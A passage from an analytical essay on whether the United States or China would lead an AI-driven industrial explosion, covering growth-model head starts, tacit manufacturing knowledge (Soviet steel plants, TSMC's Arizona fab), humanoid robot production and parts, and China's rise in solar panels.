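Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so it doubles every time output doubles. If g is the smaller country's initial growth rate, the head start it needs is

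H = (1 / g) × (1 − 1/R)

With g at 0.59, the head start needed is eight months instead of ten when measured by value added, and ten months instead of 14 against a rival twice as large. The country in front then keeps pulling away, which would be America if its head start were just long enough and China if it were slightly too short. The equation cannot hold for long, since it gives infinite output after 1/g years (about 20 months here).

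Acceleration also depends on better technology. Davidson and Hadshar say that if robot technology stayed the same, the number of robots would grow at a constant rate. Davidson's equation matches the fastest case in their estimate, in which the growth rate doubles each time the number of robots doubles. In the slowest case, the number of robots must double five times for the growth rate to double once.

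Growth might also slow down. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such models depend on an exact assumption about returns to scale. If doubling every input exactly doubles output, growth can continue at a constant rate. If output slightly less than doubles, growth gradually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles, output accelerates toward infinity. The essay also cites evidence that research productivity halves every 13 years, which makes increasing returns less plausible.

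This is a better objection to Davidson's equation than to Binder's calculation. Binder's economy grows by building copies of existing mines, mills and power plants, which requires no new ideas. Two identical steel mills with enough ore and electricity should make twice as much steel as one. Returns would fall only where something could not be copied, such as a rich ore deposit. The most serious case is oil, since expanding the economy fourfold would use up most of what is left. Binder's lower growth rates include the cost of replacing fossil fuels, but he leaves out other things that might get harder as an economy grows, such as finding sites for factories and power lines.

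The objection has less effect on the head start than on what comes after it. The table assumes a rival twice as large and an initial growth rate of 0.59. The last column takes a country that is 10% ahead once both have automated and shows its size relative to the other country's when the other has grown tenfold.

| How growth changes | Head start needed | Later size of a country that was 10% ahead |
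|---|---|---|
| Growth rate halves every five doublings | 15 months | 1.06 times the other's |
| Growth rate stays constant | 14 months | 1.10 times |
| Growth rate doubles every five doublings | 13 months | 1.16 times |
| Growth rate doubles with every doubling (Davidson's equation) | 10 months | 11 times |

Except in Davidson's case, the head start barely changes, so a small lead stays small. To dominate its rival, the leader would need technology that improved very quickly and that the rival could not copy.

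## Whether AI can replace supply chains, know-how and skilled workers

The head starts calculated so far leave out the time that many new factories need after construction before they work properly. A company can own the right building and machines and still spend years learning to make a good product with them. If American factories needed a year more of this learning than Chinese ones, the delay would use up the entire current American lead in AI, so it matters a lot whether AI could do the learning or at least shorten it. The best recent test is a Taiwanese chip plant in Arizona, which took more than four years to go from agreement to volume production even though its owner sent over a thousand people to help. AI could probably have saved some of that time, but mainly because the same process was already running in Taiwan.

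### Why a factory is hard to copy

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The manual for a metal press lists its settings, but it can't list every reason a part might come out scratched. An operator who has seen the same scratch before goes straight to the worn roller, while a newcomer with the same manual may stop the line for a day looking for the cause.

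Factories also depend on their suppliers for much of their skill. An industrial cluster is a region where one industry's manufacturers, suppliers and skilled workers are concentrated. For example, the Shenzhen electronics cluster gave the drone maker DJI its advantage over GoPro.

Suppose a motor mount cracks in a test flight on Monday. The designer thickens it and takes the drawing to a machine shop across town, which cuts a sample that evening. On Tuesday the designer finds that the new mount presses on a cable and visits the cable maker, and by Thursday the company is flying the corrected drone. A designer overseas would not discover the cable problem until the first sample arrived, and would then have to order another. With two rounds of shipping, the same fix can take a month instead of three days. An AI that got the mount right the first time would save one of those rounds, but someone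 would still have to machine the part.

Chipmaking has a similar cluster around Hsinchu, Taiwan, where TSMC is based. TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, count at least 189 semiconductor companies in Hsinchu's science park. A senior TSMC executive credits the company's success to being able to get anything it needs within an hour. Speed matters because a chip plant runs day and night. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said that if a machine broke down at one in the morning, a Taiwanese plant would fix it at two, while an American plant would wait until later that morning.

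*Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2008) measured how a large new plant affects the productivity of existing plants nearby. It compared American counties that won such a plant with the runners-up for the same plant, which show roughly what would have happened in the winning counties without it. After five years, existing plants in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. The gain was larger for plants that used workers and technology similar to the new plant's. Labor also became more expensive, so profits rose by less than productivity did.

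A gain of 12% is small for an industrial explosion, equal to about ten weeks of growth at the rate of 0.59 a year used for the head starts. But that gain came from adding one plant to a county that already had others, and a factory with no cluster around it would presumably lose much more.

Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues found that a large new plant also raised productivity at factories hundreds of miles away, if the company that owned them had another plant near the new one. Know-how apparently moves more easily within a company than between companies, which helps explain what happened in Arizona.

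### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of entire Soviet factories. The program was worth about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed the program's 304 steel plants over four decades to find out how much the machines and the teaching each mattered.

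The Soviet Union was supposed to provide every plant with both machines and training. But Soviet suppliers fell behind, and in July 1960, as relations with China collapsed, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then, 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and were running on old Chinese equipment.

Luck largely determined which plants got equipment and training. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each due to get a copy of the same Volgograd plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The experts set out late because their translators took so long to learn Chinese, and had time to train workers only at Baotou. A foreign visitor in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. Tangshan had the modern furnace too, but its workers were copying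 Soviet products "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of steel. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

The wider data show the same pattern. For about six years, plants that got only machines outperformed those that got nothing. Then their advantage shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also got training were about 20% ahead of the machine-only plants after 20 years and about 50% ahead after 40. Only the trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced their Soviet machines with modern ones as the old machines became obsolete. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive, while those of the machine-only plants did not.

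This is unusually good evidence because the plants were similar beforehand and the split between the two governments was unrelated to how well each plant was run. But it comes from a planned economy under a Western embargo, where a plant that lacked skills could not easily hire a foreign consultant.

The finding is also less discouraging for a country with good AI than it first appears. Machines alone raised output for six years, which is a long time if output doubles every year or so. However, machines might go out of date sooner in a fast-growing economy, and skill would then be needed earlier. More importantly, much of what the Soviet experts taught was not tacit. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and supervisors learned planning and statistical quality control. An AI model could teach nearly all of that today. But the experts also spent long periods inside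 the plants, and Giorcelli and Li's comparison can't separate what the Chinese engineers learned in class from what they learned on the job.

Companies sometimes transfer know-how deliberately too. Patrick McGee's *Apple in China* describes how Apple taught its Chinese suppliers to make its products. Apple did this for its own benefit, but the suppliers kept the skills.

### Copying without the owner's help

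In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli argue that copying a rival's best weapons without its help has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to the British Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, although it could buy, hack or photograph far more than Germany could.

Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are so complex that tiny faults ruin them. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they give the example of a jet engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which is too high for a single-engine fighter. At the time, Chinese companies were having trouble with engines, stealth and aerospace software. Stolen blueprints are of limited use for solving such problems. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former defense secretary Ashton Carter and others on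 tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

A reply in The Diplomat (2019) objects that they say little about the arms trade, through which countries can get advanced weapons legitimately. It adds that governments impose export controls because the technical barriers to copying aren't high enough alone. Both points seem fair, and the evidence on Chinese jets is seven years old. But the basic claim fits the Soviet case well, since Tangshan had a genuine Soviet furnace and still couldn't make good steel with it.

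If the country with the best AI used it to put tacit knowledge into words or software, factories could spread that knowledge much faster, but spies could also steal it more easily.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC first tried to make chips in the United States in 1996, when it started a joint venture called WaferTech in Washington State. It expected costs close to those in Taiwan, an expectation its founder, Morris Chang, later called "extremely naive". The plant took four years to run smoothly, and its profit margin stayed 20–25% lower than in Taiwan on identical products.

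In May 2020, under pressure from the US government, TSMC agreed to build a $12 billion plant in Phoenix. Morris Chang, the company's retired founder, predicted "a very expensive exercise in futility".

The early years seemed to prove Chang right. Rest of World, a technology publication, interviewed more than 20 current and former employees for a 2024 report. In 2021 TSMC had flown about 600 American recruits to its most advanced plant, in Tainan, Taiwan, for training that typically lasted one to two years. Nearly all the conversation there was in Mandarin or Taiwanese. Many trainees relied on Google Translate, but the company forbade them to upload work documents, so one engineer tried copying Chinese characters into a handwriting-recognition program. One manager told a trainee to follow the daily handover meetings by looking at the slides.

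Some of the Americans also said they mostly watched. One compared it to watching a teacher solve 500 math problems on the board and never solving one himself. Dozens quit before finishing. Taiwanese engineers found the Americans unwilling to work the 12-hour days that TSMC's engineers are used to.

In July 2023, TSMC announced that production at its Arizona plant would probably slip from late 2024 to 2025. Fortune (2023) reported that its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" with experience building a chip plant, and said the company might fly in technicians from Taiwan to train local ones. Construction unions disputed this, complaining of safety hazards and asking whether the shortage was an excuse to bring in cheaper labor.

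The plant began volume production in late 2024, about when TSMC had originally planned, with a great deal of Taiwanese help. About half of its 2,200 employees in early 2024 had come from Taiwan, and three of the five main construction firms were Taiwanese.

In October 2024, the head of TSMC's Arizona business said that early yields, meaning the share of chips that work, were about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that the comparison favors Arizona, because TSMC had already perfected the process over more than two years in Taiwan and Arizona was mostly making small chips. One flaw can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to contain one. If flaws fell at random at a rate of one per 10 square centimeters, about 90% of chips the size of Arizona's early ones would be perfect, compared with 45% of the largest AI chips. A 2026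 announcement from the City of Phoenix claims only that yields are comparable to Taiwan's, which is still impressive for a new workforce.

TSMC's weaker network of suppliers in Arizona has caused problems that training could not prevent. In Taiwan, TSMC runs its own gas facilities, but in Arizona it buys gas from Linde, an outside company. An outage there in 2025 sent impure gas into the plant and ruined millions of dollars' worth of chips. The plant's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, though the outage may not explain the whole drop. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had yet to open in Arizona.

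### What Arizona costs

TSMC's finance chief said in July 2026 that a chip plant costs four to five times as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The cost is higher partly because TSMC was starting on an empty site with inexperienced builders. It brought in construction workers from states like Texas and spent about $35 million on consultants to deal with American regulations, DIGITIMES reported in 2025. Permits also take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan.

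Estimates of the cost of running the plant are further apart. The analysis firm TechInsights calculated that processing a wafer (the silicon disc that holds the chips) costs less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. Wccftech reports that depreciation, the share of the cost of buildings and equipment charged to each wafer, is four times as high as in Taiwan, partly because the American plant makes fewer wafers. These figures are hard to reconcile unless TechInsights assumed a plant that makes about as many wafers as a Taiwanese one.

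TSMC's forecast suggests that the company can easily afford the difference. It expects its overseas plants to take two to three percentage points off its gross margin at first and three to four points later. That margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). The Arizona business lost about $1.25 billion over its first four years, but it earned TSMC roughly $500 million a quarter in the first half of 2026.

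The project has grown as a result. TSMC's planned investment is now $265 billion, and it broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on December 4, 2026 (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). Only the first plant is making chips, including more than 100 million for Apple this year. Workers finished the structure of the second in 2025 and are still installing its equipment. TSMC told investors in October that it had brought forward the start of volume production there to the third quarter of 2027. It began building its first local packaging plant, which will join separate chips into finished processors, only this year.

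TSMC's Arizona buildout still depends on engineers from Taiwan. In May, TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings, with few experienced Americans to replace them. TSMC also listed water, regulation and slow visas among its difficulties.

### What the success shows

TSMC's Arizona plant shows that advanced manufacturing can leave its original cluster. American workers there now make chips, some of the most complicated objects in the world, about as reliably as Taiwanese workers do, and the plant is profitable.

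But TSMC's transfer to Arizona is a favorable case. TSMC wanted the transfer to work, owned the process, had a customer waiting and could send a thousand engineers. None of these advantages would apply to an American company trying to match a Chinese manufacturer that preferred to keep its secrets. Arizona also remains a small part of TSMC's capacity, over 90% of which was in Taiwan in late 2025.

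The time it took is more worrying for the United States than the cost. About four and a half years passed between the agreement and volume production, and an economy growing at 0.59 a year would double almost four times in that period. Construction was only part of the delay. The second plant will spend about two years between a finished structure and volume production, while engineers install the equipment, adjust it until it makes good chips consistently, and wait for customers to test their designs on it. Even if robots put up the structure in a month, most of that work would remain.

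### Experienced workers are scarce in both countries

In Phoenix, TSMC was short of people who had already built and run a modern chip plant. They were scarce because the United States had gone about a decade without developing such plants, as TSMC's chief executive noted. The company's first three plants there need only 6,000 people, and the area has more than 140,000 jobs in occupations relevant to chipmaking, according to a local business group cited by TSMC. The company also trains technicians who have no degree.

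China has far more factory workers, so it has many more people who could teach others. But its factory workforce is aging, and the government wants AI to do jobs that are hard to fill. China can also lack experience in making particular products, as its difficulties with jet engines showed.

An industrial explosion would make experienced workers scarce everywhere. If the number of factories doubled every year and each new one needed as many people as the old ones, only a quarter of the jobs could go to someone with at least two years' experience, even if no one retired. Two years is about as long as the slower American trainees spent in Tainan. China would start with more experts, but even four times as many would put it only two doublings, or two years, ahead. After that, it would need AI to supply the skill as much as the United States would.

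### What AI could teach

The first stage of an industrial explosion, in which AI directs human workers, depends on AI being able to turn novices into competent workers quickly. Several examples from Arizona show where AI could help.

The language barrier is the easiest problem for AI to solve. TSMC's American trainees in Tainan lost months to meetings they couldn't follow and documents they couldn't read. A model running on TSMC's own computers could have translated both without sending any secrets to Google. It could also have answered the trainees' questions when their Taiwanese partners were too busy. But this problem came from training Americans in Taiwan, so a Chinese company expanding at home wouldn't have it.

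Simulation might help trainees who can only watch a working machine because a mistake would ruin expensive wafers. They could practice on a simulated machine and encounter a year's worth of rare faults in a week. Pilots already train this way, and flight simulators work well because engineers understand flight and have recorded many hours of it. The accuracy of a simulated chip line would be limited by the quality of the records of how real lines fail.

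Cameras and sensors could record what an experienced technician looked at, heard and adjusted each time a machine failed. From those records, an AI might learn to connect the symptoms with the repair, even if the technician couldn't explain the connection. It could then guide a newcomer through the same repair by phone or headset. The skill would still be tacit, in that no one had written it down, but it would no longer take years to pass on.

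AI's largest advantage is probably that it can work in every plant at once. An engineer who solves a fault in Tainan can tell a few colleagues and may eventually spend three years working in Phoenix. A model that learned the same fix could apply it in every factory the next day. Giroud and colleagues' finding about distant plants suggests that even ordinary companies gain from sharing what one site learns. While the Phoenix plant was behind schedule, TSMC had some Phoenix engineers work remotely for its Tainan plant, so at least some of this work can be done off-site.

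AI could do much less about impure gas, missing suppliers or the water supply in a desert. It might have spotted the gas problem sooner and saved some wafers, but TSMC would have needed a better gas plant to prevent the problem.

### What only a running plant can teach

The most serious objection is that AI would have to learn from data that only working factories produce. Text on the internet explains how a chip plant works in general, but not how a particular machine drifts after 10,000 wafers, because the company that knows keeps it secret. When a process is new, no one knows its faults yet. Engineers find them by running the process, and an AI would have to do the same.

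A smarter AI would need fewer trials, as a smarter engineer does, because it could choose each test more carefully and notice patterns that people miss. TSMC's Arizona plant had a similar head start, and did so well partly because the company had already spent two years finding the faults elsewhere. But some trials take a long time to run. Testing whether a part lasts for a year takes a year, unless engineers can find a reliable way to speed up the wear.

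Companies would also need to check their existing records. Five former American employees told Rest of World that TSMC engineers sometimes falsified or cherry-picked data to satisfy managers or customers. An AI trained on those records would learn some of these distortions along with the process. New sensors would avoid part of this problem, but a company can install them only where it already has a plant.

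If this objection is right, whoever owns the factories has an advantage. China has more of them in most industries, and its government already plans to collect industrial data for AI. A Chinese company could train a weaker model on records of millions of real faults, while an American company with a better model might have almost no such records. It isn't obvious which would run a factory better, though the Chinese company probably would if the product were familiar, and the American company might if it were new.

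In some industries, American companies could learn from their own plants and from allied companies like TSMC, if those companies were willing to share their data. TSMC has moved a process to America, but it has kept most of its production and engineers in Taiwan. In industries where all the best plants are Chinese, the United States would lack both the data and a partner willing to send a thousand engineers.

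## Who makes the robots

Robotics is becoming one of those industries. In 2025 China installed nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, and Chinese companies now make about nine in ten of the world's humanoid robots. But an industrial explosion would need so many humanoids that even China would have to build most of its production lines from scratch. Car plants that could switch to making robots may therefore matter more than today's robot makers, and China makes only about three times as many cars as the United States. China's lead in robot parts would probably be harder to overcome.

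### Industrial robots

Most industrial robots are arms fixed to the floor that weld, lift or place things in a programmed sequence. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 and now have 5 million at work, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Countries rank very differently when the federation counts robots per worker instead of total robots, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

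| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |

China's share of the world's new robots rose from 54% in 2024 to 59%. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) estimates that China has around 2 million robots at work. The United States has just under 13 million factory workers, which suggests it has about 400,000 robots, so China has roughly five times as many.

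Robots per worker is a less reliable guide than it looks. For 2023, the International Federation of Robotics ranked China third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. The federation then switched to new Chinese labor statistics, and China dropped to 22nd place with 166 robots per 10,000 workers, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* reported. China's ranking fell because the statistics changed, not because it had fewer robots. The measure mostly reflects how much work a country has left to automate, and China still has a great deal of work to automate.

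Which industries are buying the robots matters more, because metals and machinery would have to expand most in an industrial explosion. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations in China's metal and machinery industry rose 44% to 78,700, about twice the American total for all industries.

Chinese companies made 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%, down from 57% a year earlier. They sold 15% more robots, but foreign suppliers' sales grew 27%. China still depends on foreign brands for almost half of its new robots, but a trade cutoff would not stop all of that supply, because several foreign brands have factories in China and the Chinese company Midea owns the German robot maker KUKA.

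Epoch AI estimates that production of robot arms doubles only about every eight years, which is far from explosive growth. These arms do the jobs that are easiest to automate, and people still do most of the rest. To replace those people, factories would need machines that can move around and handle unfamiliar objects.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoids are the most obvious candidates, since they can use equipment designed for people. Estimates of humanoid shipments vary a lot. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) reported a count of 19,100, 97% of them from Chinese makers. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

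*Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) and *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) give different figures for China's share, though both cite the research firm IDC. The most likely explanation is that Chinese companies made 95% of the robots and Chinese customers bought 78%.

The table's 2025 shares are estimates by the research firm Omdia, published by Robotics and Automation News (2026), and cover about 13,000 robots. The 2026 numbers are from Counterpoint.

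| Maker | Country | Share of shipments, 2025 | Robots shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 39% | 9,700 |
| Unitree | China | 32% | over 7,000 |
| UBTech | China | 7% | about 1,000 |
| Leju | China | 4% | 650 |
| Galbot | China | not listed separately | over 1,100 |
| Figure AI | United States | 2% | under 650 |
| Agility | United States | 1% | under 650 |
| Tesla | United States | 1% | under 650 |

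Shipments have continued to rise, passing 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and 38,000 for the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). American companies can expand quickly too. The website CNMRA reports that Figure AI went from making one robot a day to one an hour in 120 days. But that is about 55 a week, while AgiBot shipped more than 370 a week in the first half of the year.

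Few of these robots do factory work. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, over 60% were used for entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% were used to greet or serve customers, 13% for manufacturing, and 5% for warehouses and logistics. That puts about 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses worldwide. TechNode, which counted fewer robots, puts "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%, but that category presumably includes robots that perform in shops and theme parks. IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of deployments.

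China's lead in humanoids is mostly in robots sold for shows and laboratories. Chan (2026), in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*, quotes a venture capitalist who says companies can't move to real mass production without more demand. Many of the Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, and the government has warned of a bubble among the country's 140 or more manufacturers. The robots that collect training data may be the most valuable, because they could add to China's advantage in industrial data.

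### Why factories buy so few

Price is not the main obstacle. Some Chinese humanoids cost less than $6,000, and the most expensive in Chan's report costs $99,000. Morgan Stanley put the average at $46,000 in 2025. But the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank, considers humanoids far too expensive for widespread use and reports that those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

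But a $46,000 robot that ran day and night, doing half the work of a $30-an-hour worker on each shift, would save about $2,500 a week and pay for itself in 18 weeks. At a quarter of that wage, it would still pay for itself in less than a year and a half. If the robots could do this, factories would be buying them by the hundred thousand. Factories aren't buying that many, which suggests that the robots reach half of human speed only on a few simple tasks, or that they need people nearby to set them up and step in when they fail.

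Robot prices would probably fall a long way if robots became useful. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd, 2025) assumes that costs drop 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Todd's starting figures are $100,000 a robot and 10,000 robots a year, so the cost would reach $10,000 after about ten doublings, when factories were making more than 12 million a year. Four-legged robots have already become much cheaper. Epoch AI found that Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90%, with basic models at about $1,600.

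### How well AI controls robots

In January 2025, Todd wrote that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler but were improving rapidly. Epoch AI reports that the company Physical Intelligence has managed high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. But Chan quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, who says most humanoids still can't cope with messy, unpredictable places. A cleaning service in Beijing, for example, sends a robot that can fold clothes and change garbage bags, but a human cleaner comes with it.

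A robot that succeeded 95% of the time would not be reliable enough for most production lines. If it handled 100 parts an hour, it would fail about five times an hour, and someone would have to deal with each failure unless the robot could recover by itself. The more steps a job has, the more reliable the robot must be at each one. A robot that completed each step of a ten-step job with 95% reliability would finish the whole job only about 60% of the time. To finish it 99% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

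The United States may be closer to that level of reliability. Chan reports that by some measures it is ahead in the AI that controls humanoids, while China is ahead in collecting data to train them.

Chinese robot makers are also developing their own control models. Galbot says it has successfully tested its robots on the production lines of the battery maker CATL, and AgiBot has robots working in groups on electronics and car-parts lines. If America does have better control software, it may be the first to have a robot that factories want in large numbers, but it would then have to manufacture those robots.

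### The parts

Most of a humanoid robot's hard-to-make parts are in its joints. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint has a reducer, a compact set of gears that lowers the speed and increases the force. Screws convert the motor's rotation into a straight push, and encoders and torque sensors measure the joint's position and the force on it.

Epoch AI calculated how many humanoid robots the world's current output of each part could supply if all of it went to humanoids. For example, factories make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid needs six, so there are enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

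| Part | Main producers | Humanoids a year that world output could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Precision reducers | Japan, increasingly China | 500,000 |
| Encoders and torque sensors | Japan, Germany, United States, China | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | Europe, increasingly China | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | Japan, China, Germany | 4.5 million |
| Bearings | Japan, China, Germany, Sweden | far more than needed |
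| Batteries | China | far more than needed |
| Cameras and motion sensors | Japan, South Korea, Europe | far more than needed |

Political disputes could disrupt the supply of two other parts. The strongest motors use rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of these and has restricted their export. The advanced chips that run a robot's AI are mostly designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, so Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign suppliers.

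The table is for a fairly simple robot. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and if other makers copied that design, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But they may not have to copy it. Epoch AI points out that better software has often made up for simple hardware, and the first big markets, such as warehouses, don't require nimble fingers.

Avoiding Chinese parts would be expensive. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. This is a bigger cost increase than SemiAnalysis found for an American-built robot arm, but that arm still contains many Chinese parts.

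Even at the higher cost of $131,000, Binder's capable robot would pay for itself in six months by doing $5,000 of work a week, so buyers would still want as many as they could get. The more serious problem is that non-Chinese suppliers might be unable to make enough parts at any price. They would have to expand output many times over, while Chinese makers did the same with suppliers, assemblers and customers in one place.

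### How fast production could rise

Epoch AI considers a scenario in which robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer production grows quickly. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

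Even the lowest of those rates is about 30 times the roughly 50,000 robots that companies will ship in 2026. Binder's model requires tens of millions of robots within a few years. At 10 million a year, the first 30 million would take three years. On Epoch AI's figures, a shortage of robots could further slow the already slow early years of an industrial explosion.

Today's robot factories would supply very little of this. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, equal to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also take 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, and either country could find that many people.

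Existing car plants could provide the space to build humanoid robots. A robot factory can make almost as many humanoids per square foot as a car plant makes cars, about 0.09 a year compared with 0.1. America builds roughly 10 million vehicles a year, so its car plants have room to assemble about 9 million humanoids a year, and China's have room for about three times as many. No country would stop making cars altogether, but converting a third of America's plants would make room for 3 million robots a year.

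Conversion would also reduce America's disadvantage in construction. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles. Tesla took eight months to go from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production. An American company converting an old plant could therefore start about as soon as a Chinese company building a new one, but the American company would have to give up the plant's car production.

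Todd is much more optimistic about conversion, and suggests the world could make a billion robots a year within five years. Todd bases that estimate on the weight of material in cars and robots. A robot weighs far less than a car, so the same metal makes many more robots. All the world's car plants could assemble only about 80 million if output is estimated from floor space. Floor space seems the better guide, because the hard part of making a humanoid is assembling dozens of precise joints, and a lighter joint is no quicker to assemble.

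Parts would limit production before floor space did. Making 3 million humanoids a year would require six times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now, and making 10 million would require 20 times as many. Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometers and they don't need clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand were high enough. Most of the growth is likely to be in China, where manufacturers accept lower profits and are already taking business from the Japanese companies that led the industry.

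America would therefore depend on Japan, at least at first. It could try to build its own reducer industry, but in the Second World War it took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with enormous government spending. If China reached 3 million robots a year just one year before America did, that lead would be longer than America's current lead in AI.

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots. Such robots would matter most after the first few million were at work. A country with fewer robots but much better control software could then catch up, provided its robots could both make and assemble reducers.

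## How China overtook the first movers in solar panels, batteries and electric cars

Better control software could give America an early lead in useful robots, but the country that invents a technology often loses the industry. An American laboratory made the first practical solar cell, a Japanese company sold the first lithium-ion batteries, and Japanese and American companies were the first to sell modern electric cars in large numbers. China now makes most of the world's supply of all three. Its companies usually went from newcomers to leaders in less than ten years, and they relied heavily on foreign equipment and customers. A country trying to catch up in robots or AI chips would have less access to both, because governments now restrict much of what companies used to sell freely.

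### Solar panels

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American phone company AT&T, made the first modern silicon solar cell in 1954. According to the think tank MacroPolo, the cells were so expensive that almost the only customer was NASA, which needed them for satellites. The US government paid for research and bought panels after the oil shock of 1973, but its support declined in the 1980s.

Greg Nemet, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed 75 people in 18 countries for *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*. According to the book, Japanese electronics companies then kept solar technology alive in niche markets, and in 1994 Japan began the first large program of rooftop subsidies. Germany followed in 2000 with a guaranteed price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the market. German companies also developed equipment that automated panel production.

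Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, bought that equipment and used it to build much larger factories. Chinese companies bought about $30 billion of machinery from Europe, the United States and Japan, much of it with money from Western investors, and sold most of the panels to Germany and its neighbors. By about 2008 China was the largest producer, although it had hardly any solar power of its own. When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, the Chinese government created a home market to save the industry, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. By then, German electricity customers had paid for much of the growth of the Chinese companies that were driving German ones out of business. Q-Cells, a German company that was the world's largest cell maker in 2008, filed for insolvency in 2012.

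Chinese solar output grew 76% a year from 2004 to 2013, or about 160-fold in total. That is nearly as fast as the roughly 80% a year (a continuous rate of 0.59) that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, even though the solar factories had human workers. But a single industry can draw its workers, machines and materials from the rest of the economy.

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, measured how much of this growth came from subsidies. Local governments provided most of the early support, and 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted a solar subsidy by 2020. The study compared these cities with cities that never adopted one, weighted so that both groups had followed the same path beforehand. After a city introduced subsidies, its solar companies filed 64% more patents (21.5 a year on average instead of 13.1) and the number of companies rose by about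 a fifth. The gains lasted at least 13 years.

Subsidizing factories did much more for a city's own solar industry than subsidizing installation. Installation subsidies had no statistically significant effect on it, probably because customers could buy panels made elsewhere. Germany had a similar experience on a larger scale.

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modelled the whole Chinese industry to check whether subsidies had only moved factories from one city to another. They estimated that local subsidies caused 38% of the industry's revenue growth, 45% of its growth in innovation and half of the fall in prices, and that each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits. These national figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the city comparison. Even if they are right, more than half of the industry's growth had other causes.

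Chinese solar developers first copied foreign technology and later invented their own. Chinese teams had set no world records for solar cell efficiency before 2005 and now set almost half of them, according to a 2026 summary by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues. In the Inside Climate News interview *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*, Nemet put China's share of solar panel production at about 85%. He had not expected it to rise so far, and he saw no real competitor among the other countries that had started making panels.

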